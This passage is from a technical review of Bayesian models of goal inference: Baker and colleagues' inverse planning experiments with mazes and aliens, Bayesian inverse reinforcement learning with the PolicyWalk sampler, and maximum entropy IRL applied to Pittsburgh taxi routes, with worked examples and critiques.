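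After each journey, the participants saw two possible paths from a new starting point and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 which one the mouse would take. In the simple condition, they leaned towards the direct path after every journey. In the complex condition, they leaned towards it just as much after the first journey, which was the same in both conditions, but became more confident with each further journey that the mouse would go through the unmarked spot.

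The model reproduced this gradual shift, but the test was modest. The data were eight average ratings, and Baker and colleagues fitted two parameters to convert the model's odds into the rating scale. They also did not compare the model with any alternative. The ratings are still evidence against the view that observers deduce a goal and are fully confident in it.

The paper also contains two simulations of the infant studies, one of them a version of the jumping circle. After an obstacle was removed, the model strongly favoured the straight path. If there had never been an obstacle, it favoured neither path much, because it had inferred a goal with a via-point, which makes another curved path quite likely. Csibra and Gergely argue that a jump over nothing is not an efficient way to get anywhere, so the infants who showed the same indifference had no goal to attribute. The looking times fit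 both explanations, but the 2006 model cannot represent the second because every agent in it has a goal. Baker and colleagues listed other types of agent, including irrational and random ones, as future work.

The other simulation is based on an imitation study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in which an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most of the 14-month-olds who watched her used their own foreheads a week later. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket round herself, only a few did, and the others pressed the box with their hands. Baker and colleagues turned this into a problem about paths. They gave the model three curved journeys, either with an obstacle that made the curves necessary or without one. The model predicted a straight path in future if there had been an obstacle, and another curved path if there had not, because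 the curve then seemed to be part of the agent's goal.

### Three kinds of goal and a rule of thumb

The 2006 simulations matched the infant results only in outline. The next two papers aimed at finer measurement, with adults and a much larger set of paths. They compare different assumptions about the goals that people attribute to others, and each assumption corresponds to one explanation of the woman in the street:

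- **Fixed goal (M1):** the agent has one goal throughout, and anything that departs from the shortest path is noise. The woman is erratic.
- **Changing goal (M2):** after each step there is some probability, γ, that the agent changes its goal. The woman changed her mind.
- **Subgoals (M3):** with some prior probability, κ, the agent has to pass through another location before its final goal. The woman had a letter to post.

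These labels follow the 2009 paper; the 2007 conference paper swaps M2 and M3. The 2009 paper adds a rule of thumb, H, under which the agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. Psychologists had proposed similar rules to explain how people recognise intentional movement. Baker and colleagues express H as the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, so that earlier steps carry no information about the present goal.

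At each step, the changing-goal model takes the goal probabilities from the previous step, moves some of each goal's probability to the other goals to allow for a change of mind, and multiplies each result by the probability of the new step under that goal. The table gives the probability that a person on the street is heading for the grocer's at the eastern end rather than the bakery at the western end. The person starts from the third corner, β is 1, and the two shops are equally likely at first. In the changing-goal model, the person has a one-in-four chance of switching to the other shop after each step.

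| Observed steps | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Last movement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, east, west | 88% | 26% | 12% |
| East, east, pause | 98% | 72% | 50% |

The fixed-goal observer treats the step west as a slip. The observer who looks only at the last movement forgets the first two steps as soon as the person pauses. The changing-goal observer reacts quickly to the turn but still remembers the earlier steps during the pause.

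### Judging a goal from part of a path

Baker and colleagues reported two experiments with 16 people each in 2007, and experiments of the same design with a fuller analysis in 2009. The participants, who came from MIT, watched small circles move around a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high, and were told the circles were intelligent aliens filmed by scientists. A wall extended up from the bottom edge of the maze, either solid or with a gap in the middle. Goal A was always in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, while goal C was in one of four positions.

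In Experiment 1, the animation stopped partway along the path. Participants picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the others were relative to it. The 2009 paper reports 99 different stimuli.

People's ratings depended on what the alien could have done but did not do. If the wall was solid and the alien went round the top of it, people gave A and B similar ratings, since this was nearly the shortest way to either. If the wall had a gap and the alien went round it anyway, people rated B much lower, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. When the alien then turned towards B, people quickly switched to B. The changing-goal model reproduces all of these patterns.

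Baker and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its probabilities and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The 2009 figures come from bootstrap cross-validation, a resampling method that keeps a model from scoring higher merely because it has more adjustable parameters.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal so far | Experiment 2: earlier goal in hindsight | Experiment 3: future path |
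|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1 the changing-goal model beats the last-movement rule by a hundredth. The difference is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that people use the earlier path, which the rule does not. Baker and colleagues note that all four models made similar predictions on most trials, so they looked separately at the mazes with a gap, at the point where the alien had just passed the wall and its latest step pointed equally towards A and B. When it had gone round the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-movement rule rated them about equal. These trials account for all of that rule's outliers and most of those of the fixed-goal and subgoal models.

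This argument is convincing but limited. People do use the earlier part of a path, and any account that ignores it fails on the trials designed to detect this. But most of the evidence comes from a few trials, and the very high overall correlations do little to show which model is right. In the 2007 paper, for example, one version of the changing-goal model drew a new goal at random at every step, which amounts to the last-movement rule. Its correlations reached 0.96 and 0.92, and Baker and colleagues counted them as support for the changing-goal model.

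### Judging in hindsight

In Experiment 2, the experimenters showed a new group of 16 people the alien's whole path, marked an earlier point on it, and asked which goal the alien had in mind at that moment. The 95 stimuli used the paths from Experiment 1.

The fixed-goal and subgoal models fail here because they assume that the final goal never changes. They therefore give the same answer for every marked point on a path, while people's answers changed from point to point. The changing-goal model uses what the alien did both before and after the marked point to infer the sequence of goals that best accounts for the whole path.

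The gap between the changing-goal model and the last-movement rule is wider than in Experiment 1, at 0.95 against 0.91, but still not large. In the 2007 paper, people's hindsight ratings correlated at 0.89 with the ratings the other group gave at the same points without knowing how the path ended. Seeing the ending therefore changed people's judgments only moderately, which helps to explain why a rule that ignores the ending does so well.

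### Predicting the next journey

Baker and colleagues used Experiment 3 to study when people infer a subgoal. They note that an observer can explain any path perfectly by supposing enough subgoals, one for every deviation. Somebody who strays slightly from the direct way home once has probably just strayed. If they regularly go several blocks out of their way to pass the same place, from different starting points, they probably want something there. As with the post box, Bayes' rule handles the trade-off between explaining the path and adding subgoals without an added rule. A goal with a subgoal starts with a lower prior and becomes more probable only as the detours accumulate.

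In each condition, twenty-three people saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien to the same visible goal. After each journey, they rated whether the alien would take a direct path from a new starting point or one through the possible subgoal. The experimenters varied whether the example journeys were direct, whether there was a wall that could explain a bend, and how far the possible subgoal was from the final goal.

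People predicted that the alien would take the indirect path when it had made unnecessary detours through the same square. Their confidence grew with each journey and was higher when the detours were longer. When a wall had forced the detour, or when the journeys shared no midpoint, they expected the direct path. The subgoal model matched both the pattern of these judgments and how quickly confidence grew.

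The other models do badly for opposite reasons. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct path, whatever the alien has done before. The changing-goal model and the last-movement rule had no natural way to predict a new journey, so Baker and colleagues extended them. The extended versions treat each detour as an arbitrary change of mind and predict more such changes, so they cannot learn that this alien always goes through the same square.

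### Why the best model changes

The changing-goal model best matched participants' ratings in two experiments and the subgoal model in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because participants chose the right kind of goal for what they were seeing, not because one of several models was bound to fit each experiment. To test this, they computed how probable each model made the whole set of paths in an experiment, without using any human ratings. In all three experiments, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched the ratings. In Experiment 1, the natural log probability of the paths was −642 under the changing-goal model, −652 under the subgoal model, −774 under the fixed-goal model and −779 under the last-movement rule, so an ideal learner who saw them would conclude that the aliens' goals change.

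That makes the switch between models less arbitrary, but it is a consistency check on three cases, devised after the results were in. It also doesn't address a change in the fitted parameters between Experiments 1 and 2, which used the same paths. The best value of γ rose from 0.25 to 0.65, and the best value of β fell from 2 to 0.5. The task and the cover story differed between the experiments. In Experiment 2, people were told that the scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go, and Baker and colleagues suggest that this made the aliens seem more erratic. They add that the task may have been harder, and that asking what an alien had in mind earlier may itself suggest that it changed its mind. These explanations are reasonable, but they imply that people's assumptions about an agent depend on how an experimenter describes it as well as on what it does.

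Baker and colleagues acknowledge other assumptions in their work. They built the cost of each step and the rules of movement into the models, while participants had to rely on general knowledge. They find it plausible that people assume roughly the same things, and say that future work should test this. The instructions told participants that the shapes were agents, so the experiments do not show how people decide whether a moving thing has goals at all. The models cannot represent false beliefs because the agents knew everything about the maze. Representing false beliefs would require a harder kind of planning problem, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

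The largest question is whether results from two-dimensional mazes carry over to ordinary life. The papers argue that the mathematics extends to richer settings, and that earlier research had shown that adults and infants readily see moving shapes as agents. They also concede that real human action is complex and perhaps often irrational, but offer two reasons why a rational model of the observer might still succeed. People may navigate space nearly optimally, or their idea of how others act may be more orderly than the reality, as their intuitive physics is. If the second explanation is right, the experiments show how people interpret behaviour but reveal little about how people behave. The papers also leave the mechanism open. An observer might apply a theory of how rational agents act, or might imagine planning in the agent's place to see which goal would lead them to do the same, and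 both would produce these ratings.

### Helping and hindering

The goals in these experiments were all places. But people also see one agent as helping another, or as getting in its way. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom had reported that infants as young as six months seem to do so when one shape pushes another up a hill. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), extended inverse planning to such cases by making one agent's reward depend on another's:

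R_helper = ρ × (expected reward of the other agent) − cost of the helper's own action

If ρ is positive, the agent does better when the other one does, so it helps, and if ρ is negative, it hinders. The size of ρ measures how much the other agent's success matters to it compared with its own effort. The definition does not depend on any particular movement, so it covers an agent that shoves another towards its goal, one that clears an obstacle and one that steps aside. The agent with the social goal needs a model of how the other one plans in order to plan its own actions. The observer must infer both agents' goals together, because an act counts as help only in relation to what the other agent is trying to do.

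Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults videos of 24 scenarios set in a maze with a flower and a tree. Half of the scenarios also included a boulder. Each scenario had a small agent, whose moves failed about 40 per cent of the time, and a large agent that could push both the boulder and the small agent. The researchers stopped each video at four points, which made 96 stimuli, and asked whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small agent. They compared their model with one that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and the change in that distance, whose weights they fitted to the participants' judgments.

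The two models performed similarly overall, with inverse planning correlating with people's judgments at 0.83 and the cue model at 0.77. The cue model was better at recognising who wanted the flower (0.85 against 0.79) or the tree (0.90 against 0.77), but worse at telling help from hindrance. Its correlation for the social goals was 0.44, against 0.73 for inverse planning. When the researchers fitted the cue model to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation fell to 0.42. Because the cue model was fitted directly to the judgments it had to predict, these failures are better evidence for inverse planning than the overall scores are. Ullman and colleagues also tuned inverse planning to some extent, choosing the ranges of its reward parameters partly to suit the stimuli.

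The model and people sometimes disagreed about what counted as helping. In one scenario, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large one came up from below, pushed it a single step closer and walked off to the tree. People saw this as clearly helping. The model did not infer helping, because the small agent would probably have arrived anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with something they think is very unlikely to succeed, while an agent in the model helps only if the other has some chance of a worthwhile reward. Some of the same researchers later returned to studying infants. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) used a Bayesian model alongside experiments with 10-month-olds to ask whether infants judge helpers by the helpers' mental states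 or by something simpler.

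## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, 2007 to 2008

While Baker and colleagues were testing their models on volunteers at MIT, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir at the University of Illinois were applying Bayes' rule to the problem that Ng and Russell had set out in 2000. Ng and Russell had picked one reward function out of the many that fit the observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir thought that a typical record of behaviour holds too little information to justify a single answer, so they set out to compute how probable each candidate is.

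Their example has four states, s0 to s3, and an expert who keeps returning to s1. The expert's usual action in s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value s1 itself, but could equally value s2 or s3 and return to s1 only to reach it. All three reward functions are reasonable, but they would lead to different behaviour if a direct route to s2 opened.

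### The likelihood and the priors

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward, so it is not, for instance, trying out actions to learn about its surroundings. They also assume that its policy stays the same over time. The probability of the whole record is then the product of the probabilities of the separate choices:

P(record | R) = (1/Z) exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R))

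The sum runs over the observed state-action pairs, and Q* is the optimal Q-value. The observer does not need the expert's full policy and can combine records from several experts.

The denominator Z in the softmax rule depends on the reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir fold it into an overall constant when they derive the posterior. Taken literally, this would make a reward function more probable if it added the same bonus to every state, even though such a bonus has no effect on behaviour. Later authors generally write the denominator out.

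Ramachandran and Amir propose five priors over reward functions, of which all but the Ising prior treat each state separately.

| Prior | Probability proportional to | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | a constant, for r between −Rmax and Rmax | no prior knowledge |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) | most states have a negligible reward |
| Laplacian | exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | the same, with a sharper peak at zero |
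| Beta | 1/√((r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)) | planning problems with a few goal states |
| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)) | neighbouring states have related rewards |

The Beta prior puts most of its weight at the two ends of the range. As written, it is symmetric and makes good and bad states equally likely, which is an odd fit for a problem with one or two goals. The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. Its first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other. Because of the minus sign in the formula, a negative J makes similar rewards more probable.

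### Ng and Russell's algorithm as a special case

Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that, if the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. Ng and Russell subtract a penalty for large rewards, λ Σ |R(s)|. The logarithm of the Laplacian prior is −Σ |R(s)| / 2σ plus a constant, which is the same penalty with λ = 1/(2ασ). With α at 1, the penalty of 2 that gave the natural reading of the walk to the grocer's corresponds to a σ of 0.25, and the penalty of 5 that set every reward to zero corresponds to a σ of 0.1.

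The rest of the correspondence is less exact. Ng and Russell's margin keeps growing as the best action pulls further ahead of the next best, whereas the logarithm of a softmax probability levels off at zero once the best action is nearly certain. The paper omits the proof, so it is hard to tell how it resolves this difference. In 2011 Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recast several earlier algorithms as searches for the most probable reward function, including Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories. This required a more general likelihood, with a different version for each algorithm.

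### Why the average reward is enough

Someone who wants the reward function for its own sake has to reduce the posterior to a single estimate. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean and median to the most probable reward function, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest one may not represent the rest.

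Apprenticeship learning looks harder, since the learner must choose one policy while unsure which reward function is true. Ramachandran and Amir define the loss of a policy as the shortfall between what it earns and what the best policy for the true reward function would earn. They prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward function. Their argument rests on the fact that the value of a fixed policy π is linear in the rewards:

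E[V^π(s, R)] = E[w(s, π) · R] = w(s, π) · E[R]

Here w(s, π) gives the discounted time the policy π spends in each state when it starts from s. These times depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards, so averaging the policy's value over reward functions only requires averaging R. The other term in the loss, the value of the best policy, does not depend on which policy the learner picks.

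In the earlier example of the street with seven corners, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 stands on the third corner. It believes the right destination is either the grocer's or the bakery, and being at the right one earns a reward of 1 per moment. Walking to the grocer's and staying there yields a total discounted reward of 6.56 if the grocer's is right, and the nearer bakery yields 8.1 if the bakery is right. The learner should therefore head for the grocer's once its probability exceeds about 55 per cent. That probability is all it needs from the posterior if the aim is good average performance, but avoiding rare disasters requires the whole distribution.

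Choi and Kim found a case in which the posterior mean of the reward function leads to a different policy from the expert's. Five states stand in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the leftmost state and 1 in the rightmost, so the best policy is to choose the first action everywhere, and the expert is recorded doing so in every state. Even with the prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the return action in the leftmost state. The most probable reward function gives the expert's policy, but the mean does not, because it averages over every possible reward function, including those that would make the expert's choices mistakes.

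The example does not refute the theorem. A learner who believes the posterior also believes that the expert errs as often as α implies, and so should sometimes overrule the expert. Choi and Kim's objection is better read as a warning that the mean is unreliable when α or the prior is wrong, as they usually are. Their experiments on grids of 576 and 1,024 states only partly support the warning. With a Gaussian prior, which matched how they had generated the rewards, the most probable reward function beat the mean in all four comparisons, both in distance from the true weights and in policy quality. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward function gave a better policy than the mean in three of the four, but its weights were further from the true ones in all four.

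### The PolicyWalk sampler

Nobody can write down the posterior mean in closed form, even for a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that take a random walk through the possible answers and visit each one in proportion to its probability. The walk needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities at a time, so the overall constant drops out. What remains expensive is the likelihood, because Q* for a new reward function normally requires solving the planning problem again. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, carries the current optimal policy along with the current rewards:

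1. Start from a random reward function on a grid with spacing δ, and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick one of the neighbouring reward functions on the grid at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards.
4. If some action now beats the policy's own action in some state, update the policy, starting from the old one.
5. Move to the new reward function with probability equal to the ratio of its posterior probability to the current one's, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise stay. Return to step 2.

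Step 3 takes little computation for the same reason that the average reward is enough. With the policy fixed, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards. Most small changes to the rewards do not change which policy is optimal. In the earlier example of the busker on the fourth corner, walking past to the grocer's stays optimal until the music is worth more than 0.81 per moment. If the sampler moves that reward from 0.3 to 0.4, it has no planning to do. If it moves the reward from 0.8 to 0.9, it has to revise the policy, which usually takes a few steps because the new policy resembles the old one.

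A random walk is useful for sampling only if the influence of its starting point fades reasonably soon. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in a number of steps that grows as N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states. Such walks are known to converge quickly when the logarithm of the target probability is concave, with a single broad peak. The log posterior here is not concave, because Q* is a maximum over policies. With about one observation per state, the proof bounds the departure from concavity by 2αN·Rmax/(1 − γ), and the number of steps grows exponentially with this quantity. The theorem therefore requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N.

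The condition does restrict the model, although Ramachandran and Amir say that it is "not really a restriction" because one can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy. Only the product of α and the rewards matters, so shrinking the rewards while α stays fixed amounts to assuming a less reliable expert. On the seven-corner street, the condition would limit rewards to about 1/7 in either direction. With α at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, even a person who gets the maximum at the grocer's and the minimum everywhere else would step east from the sixth corner only 42 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for someone moving at random, so the observer would learn very little from that person's choices. Raising α makes the choices informative again but also brings back the exponential factor. That factor is about 10¹⁷ even for these values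 of α and γ, so the theorem describes how the running time grows but is no help in deciding how long to run the sampler.

Later measurements suggest that PolicyWalk's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed it on small grids. They counted effective samples, a measure that adjusts for the similarity between successive steps of the walk.

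| States | PolicyWalk, seconds per effective sample | ValueWalk, seconds per effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 0.71 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 0.77 |

Their own method, ValueWalk, works from Q-values to rewards. It proposes a set of Q-values and computes the rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the next state, which takes a single step and no planning. Both samplers gave matching posteriors, so skipping the planning did not reduce accuracy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used PolicyWalk in its experiments for one kind of environment. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replaced sampling with an approximate posterior over Q-values and were the first to train a Bayesian method from raw pixels, on two Atari games. They kept the 2007 likelihood,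 a softmax over optimal Q-values.

### Experiments on simulated experts

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated Markov decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states, with rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of agent to supply the behaviour. One learned by trial and error, and they kept it from fully converging so that it was good but not optimal. The other planned ahead for a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than the task called for. With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk beat Ng and Russell's algorithm by a wide margin, both in the distance between inferred and true rewards and in the loss of the resulting policy.

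Ng and Russell's method assumes an optimal expert, and neither agent was optimal, so the comparison favoured the Bayesian method, which allows for mistakes. The short-sighted agent is the more interesting test because its errors do not fit the softmax rule either. It errs in the same direction every time, whereas errors under the rule are random and rarer the worse they are. The Bayesian method still worked, though the agent was only mildly short-sighted, since it looked nearly as far ahead as it should.

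Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior itself for a process with 16 states. They plotted the generated reward functions that had led an expert to the same trajectory beside samples from PolicyWalk, and the two sets of points looked very similar.

The last experiment compared priors in a simple adventure game, where an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state records the agent's position and a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has a key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact often have similar rewards. For example, a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and the Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors. This shows that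 a suitable prior helps an observer who already knows how the rewards are related. They left open how to construct such a prior for other problems.

Programs generated all the behaviour in these experiments, so the experiments could not test whether people choose as the likelihood assumes. The paper suggests uses that involve people, such as a poker program that learns how much its opponent cares about money and which hands the opponent likes to play, but it does not try them.

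### Maximum entropy over whole paths

The first large test on human behaviour came a year later, with a different likelihood. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn how taxi drivers choose their routes. They began from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's feature totals, and from its main gap, which is that many mixtures of policies match the totals equally well and the method offers no reason to prefer one. They used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, it selects the most evenly spread one, which adds no preference that the data do not require. The result has a simple form:

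P(path) = (1/Z) exp(θ · f(path))

Here f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ is the vector of reward weights. Paths with the same reward are equally probable, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

To fit the weights, Ziebart and colleagues raise each one when the expert's total for that feature exceeds the model's expected total and lower it when the expert's total is smaller. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the objective has a single peak, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower one. At the peak the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's performance still applies. The number of paths grows too fast with length to list them all, so the algorithm works backward from the possible end points, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that leave each state.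 It turns these sums into action probabilities, then works forward to compute the model's expected number of visits to each state.

### Three routes from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues used an example to object to the per-action choice rule in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Three routes with equal reward lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 leave A on the same road and divide later, while route 3 leaves on a separate road. Under the per-action rule, a driver at A has a choice of two roads with equal Q-values and takes each with probability 50 per cent. A driver on the shared road has another equal choice at the fork, so routes 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The per-action rule also changes the three routes' probabilities on the return trip from B to A.

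The problem, which researchers on sequence models call label bias, is that a path loses probability every time it passes a junction with attractive alternatives. The best path may then not be the most probable. Suppose that route 3 is worse than the others by 0.5, with α at 1:

| | Routes 1 and 2, each | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action rule | 31% | 38% |
| Maximum entropy | 38% | 23% |

Under the per-action rule, the inferior route remains the most probable until it is worse by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. An observer who uses the rule to infer preferences from choices makes the corresponding error. If a driver who is indifferent among the routes takes each a third of the time, the observer concludes that the driver prefers the shared road to the other one.

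Whether this is an error depends on how people think about alternatives. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) found the opposite fault in models that score whole paths. They showed people a small map with an obstacle in the middle. Given one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5 per cent chose the left. A second group saw the same map with two more paths on the right, similar to the first, and 41 per cent chose the left. The exponential rule over whole paths predicts 23 per cent, because it counts each near-duplicate as a full alternative. The second group had only 37 people, who chose among drawn paths instead of driving, but the gap between 41 and 23 per cent is wide. If routes 1 and 2 differ only by which side of a square they pass, the per-action answer of 50 per cent for route 3 is probably nearer the truth than the whole-path answer of a third.

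In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a 2009 review of their own work, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues added two more complaints about the per-action rule. They wrote that the search for the best-fitting rewards has many local peaks, and that the result comes with no guarantee of good performance. Local peaks are more of a difficulty for methods that climb towards a single answer than for a sampler like PolicyWalk, though a random walk can also linger near one peak. The peaks also seem to do little harm on small problems. In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) climbed the per-action likelihood directly on two grid worlds and a sailing task, and their method did at least as well as the two rival methods. In the sailing task, the learned policy earned the same reward as the expert's.

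The maximum entropy model also had a flaw. For actions with uncertain outcomes, the 2008 paper uses an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a coin for 0 or 2. The per-action rule gives each option 50 per cent, since the Q-values are equal. The approximation averages the exponentials of the rewards and gives the coin toss 61 per cent, as though the agent could influence the coin. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that policies learned this way may steer agents towards the most random parts of the environment. In 2010, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, fixed this by letting each choice depend only on what the agent has seen so far.

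### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

This difficulty hardly arises in driving, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. Their data came from GPS records of 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering about 100,000 miles. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips, dropped the short, circular and noisy ones, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403. A path's reward depended on 22 features, including road type, speed limit, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The feature weights were the same for all trips, although each trip had its own destination.

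Each model predicted the route of an unseen trip from its start and end. The table gives the average share of the distance that each model predicted correctly, the share of trips on which it got at least 90 per cent of the distance right, and the average log probability it gave the actual route.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
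| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Per-action rule | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Per-action weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model scored best on every measure, by small but statistically significant margins. The per-action rule trailed by one and a half points in distance matched, or by one point if the learned weights are used only to pick the highest-reward route. The gap in log probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model made the average route nearly three times as probable. However, Ziebart and colleagues spread its probability over a limited class of reasonably good paths, which raises the probability of every path in that class. If the per-action model had no such limit, part of the gap does not come from the choice rule.

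The comparison also does not test the Bayesian part of Ramachandran and Amir's method. The rival model used their choice rule, but with one set of fitted weights instead of a posterior over reward functions. With thousands of trips and only 22 weights, a posterior would probably have been narrow anyway.

Ziebart and colleagues did use Bayes' rule for another purpose, to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, with a prior based on past trips. In one example, a driver heads west through the city, and the model assigns almost no probability to three destinations to the east because the route so far would be a very inefficient way to reach them. It divides the remaining probability between two western destinations, mostly according to how often drivers had gone to each before.

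## The two models side by side

One formula covers both the likelihood that Baker and colleagues published in 2006 and the one that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. Let h be a hypothesis about what the agent wants. In inverse planning h is a goal, and in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) it is a reward function. If the observer has recorded the action aₜ that the agent took in each state sₜ, then

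P(h | record) ∝ P(h) × Π [ exp(β Qₕ(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ exp(β Qₕ(sₜ, a)) ]

The product runs over the recorded steps, and the sum runs over the actions available at each step. The fraction is the softmax choice rule, and multiplying by the prior P(h) applies Bayes' rule.

The two papers fill in the Q-values differently. Baker and colleagues use

Q(s, a) = −C(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = Σ P(a | s) Q(s, a)

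where C(a) is the cost of the action and V(s) averages over the agent's own noisy choices. Ramachandran and Amir use the optimal Q-value from Bellman's equation, with a reward that depends only on the state. The table lists this difference with the others.

| | Inverse planning (2006) | Bayesian IRL (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | A square to reach, perhaps via another square | A number for every state |
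| Prior | Favours simple goals by a fixed factor | Usually the same distribution for each state separately |
| After the present step, the agent | Keeps choosing noisily | Acts optimally |
| Costs of moving | Known to the observer | Part of the unknown reward |
| Discounting | None; costs stop at the goal | Discount factor below 1 |
| Evidence | The agent's positions | The agent's states and actions |
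| Computation | A sum over all goals | A random walk through reward functions |
| Test | Human ratings | The true reward, and the loss from the learned policy |

The difference in evidence matters only when actions can fail. Bajgar and colleagues note that an observer who sees the actions can leave the transition probabilities out of the likelihood, because they are the same under every reward function and cancel. An observer who sees only positions has to add up the probabilities of all the actions that could have produced each move. Suppose a person chooses to go right 88 per cent of the time if their goal is on the right and 12 per cent of the time if it is on the left, and one step in five slips the opposite way. If both goals start out equally probable, seeing the person choose to go right makes the right-hand goal 88 per cent probable, but seeing them end up further right makes it only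 73 per cent probable. Moves never failed in the mazes of the psychology experiments, so the difference disappears there.

### Five cells in a row

A small example shows how similar the models are. A person stands in the middle of five cells in a row and wants to reach either the left end or the right end. They can step left or right, or stay put if in an end cell. Each step has a reward of −1, β is 1, and the two goals are equally likely at first. The example uses optimal Q-values, as Bayesian IRL does.

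If the person wants the right end, a step right from the middle has a Q-value of −2 and a step left has −4. The softmax rule therefore gives the step right a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If they want the left end, the same step has a probability of 0.12. After seeing one step right, the observer gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.88. The gap between the Q-values is also 2 at the next cell, so two steps right have a probability of 0.776 under the right-hand goal and 0.014 under the left-hand goal. The posterior for the right-hand goal then rises to 0.98.

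This becomes Bayesian IRL if each goal is written as a list of rewards, one per cell. The right-hand goal becomes (−1, −1, −1, −1, 0) and the left-hand goal becomes (0, −1, −1, −1, −1). At each moment, the person receives the reward for the cell they are in. The Q-values are again −2 and −4, so the posterior is the same. Inverse planning with a fixed goal is therefore Bayesian IRL with a prior that puts all its weight on a few reward lists, apart from the difference in how the agent behaves later.

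The two versions differ slightly once the person arrives. In inverse planning the journey ends there, but under the reward list the person keeps choosing and stays in the right-hand cell with a probability of 73 per cent at each moment. An observer who watches them stay therefore learns a little more.

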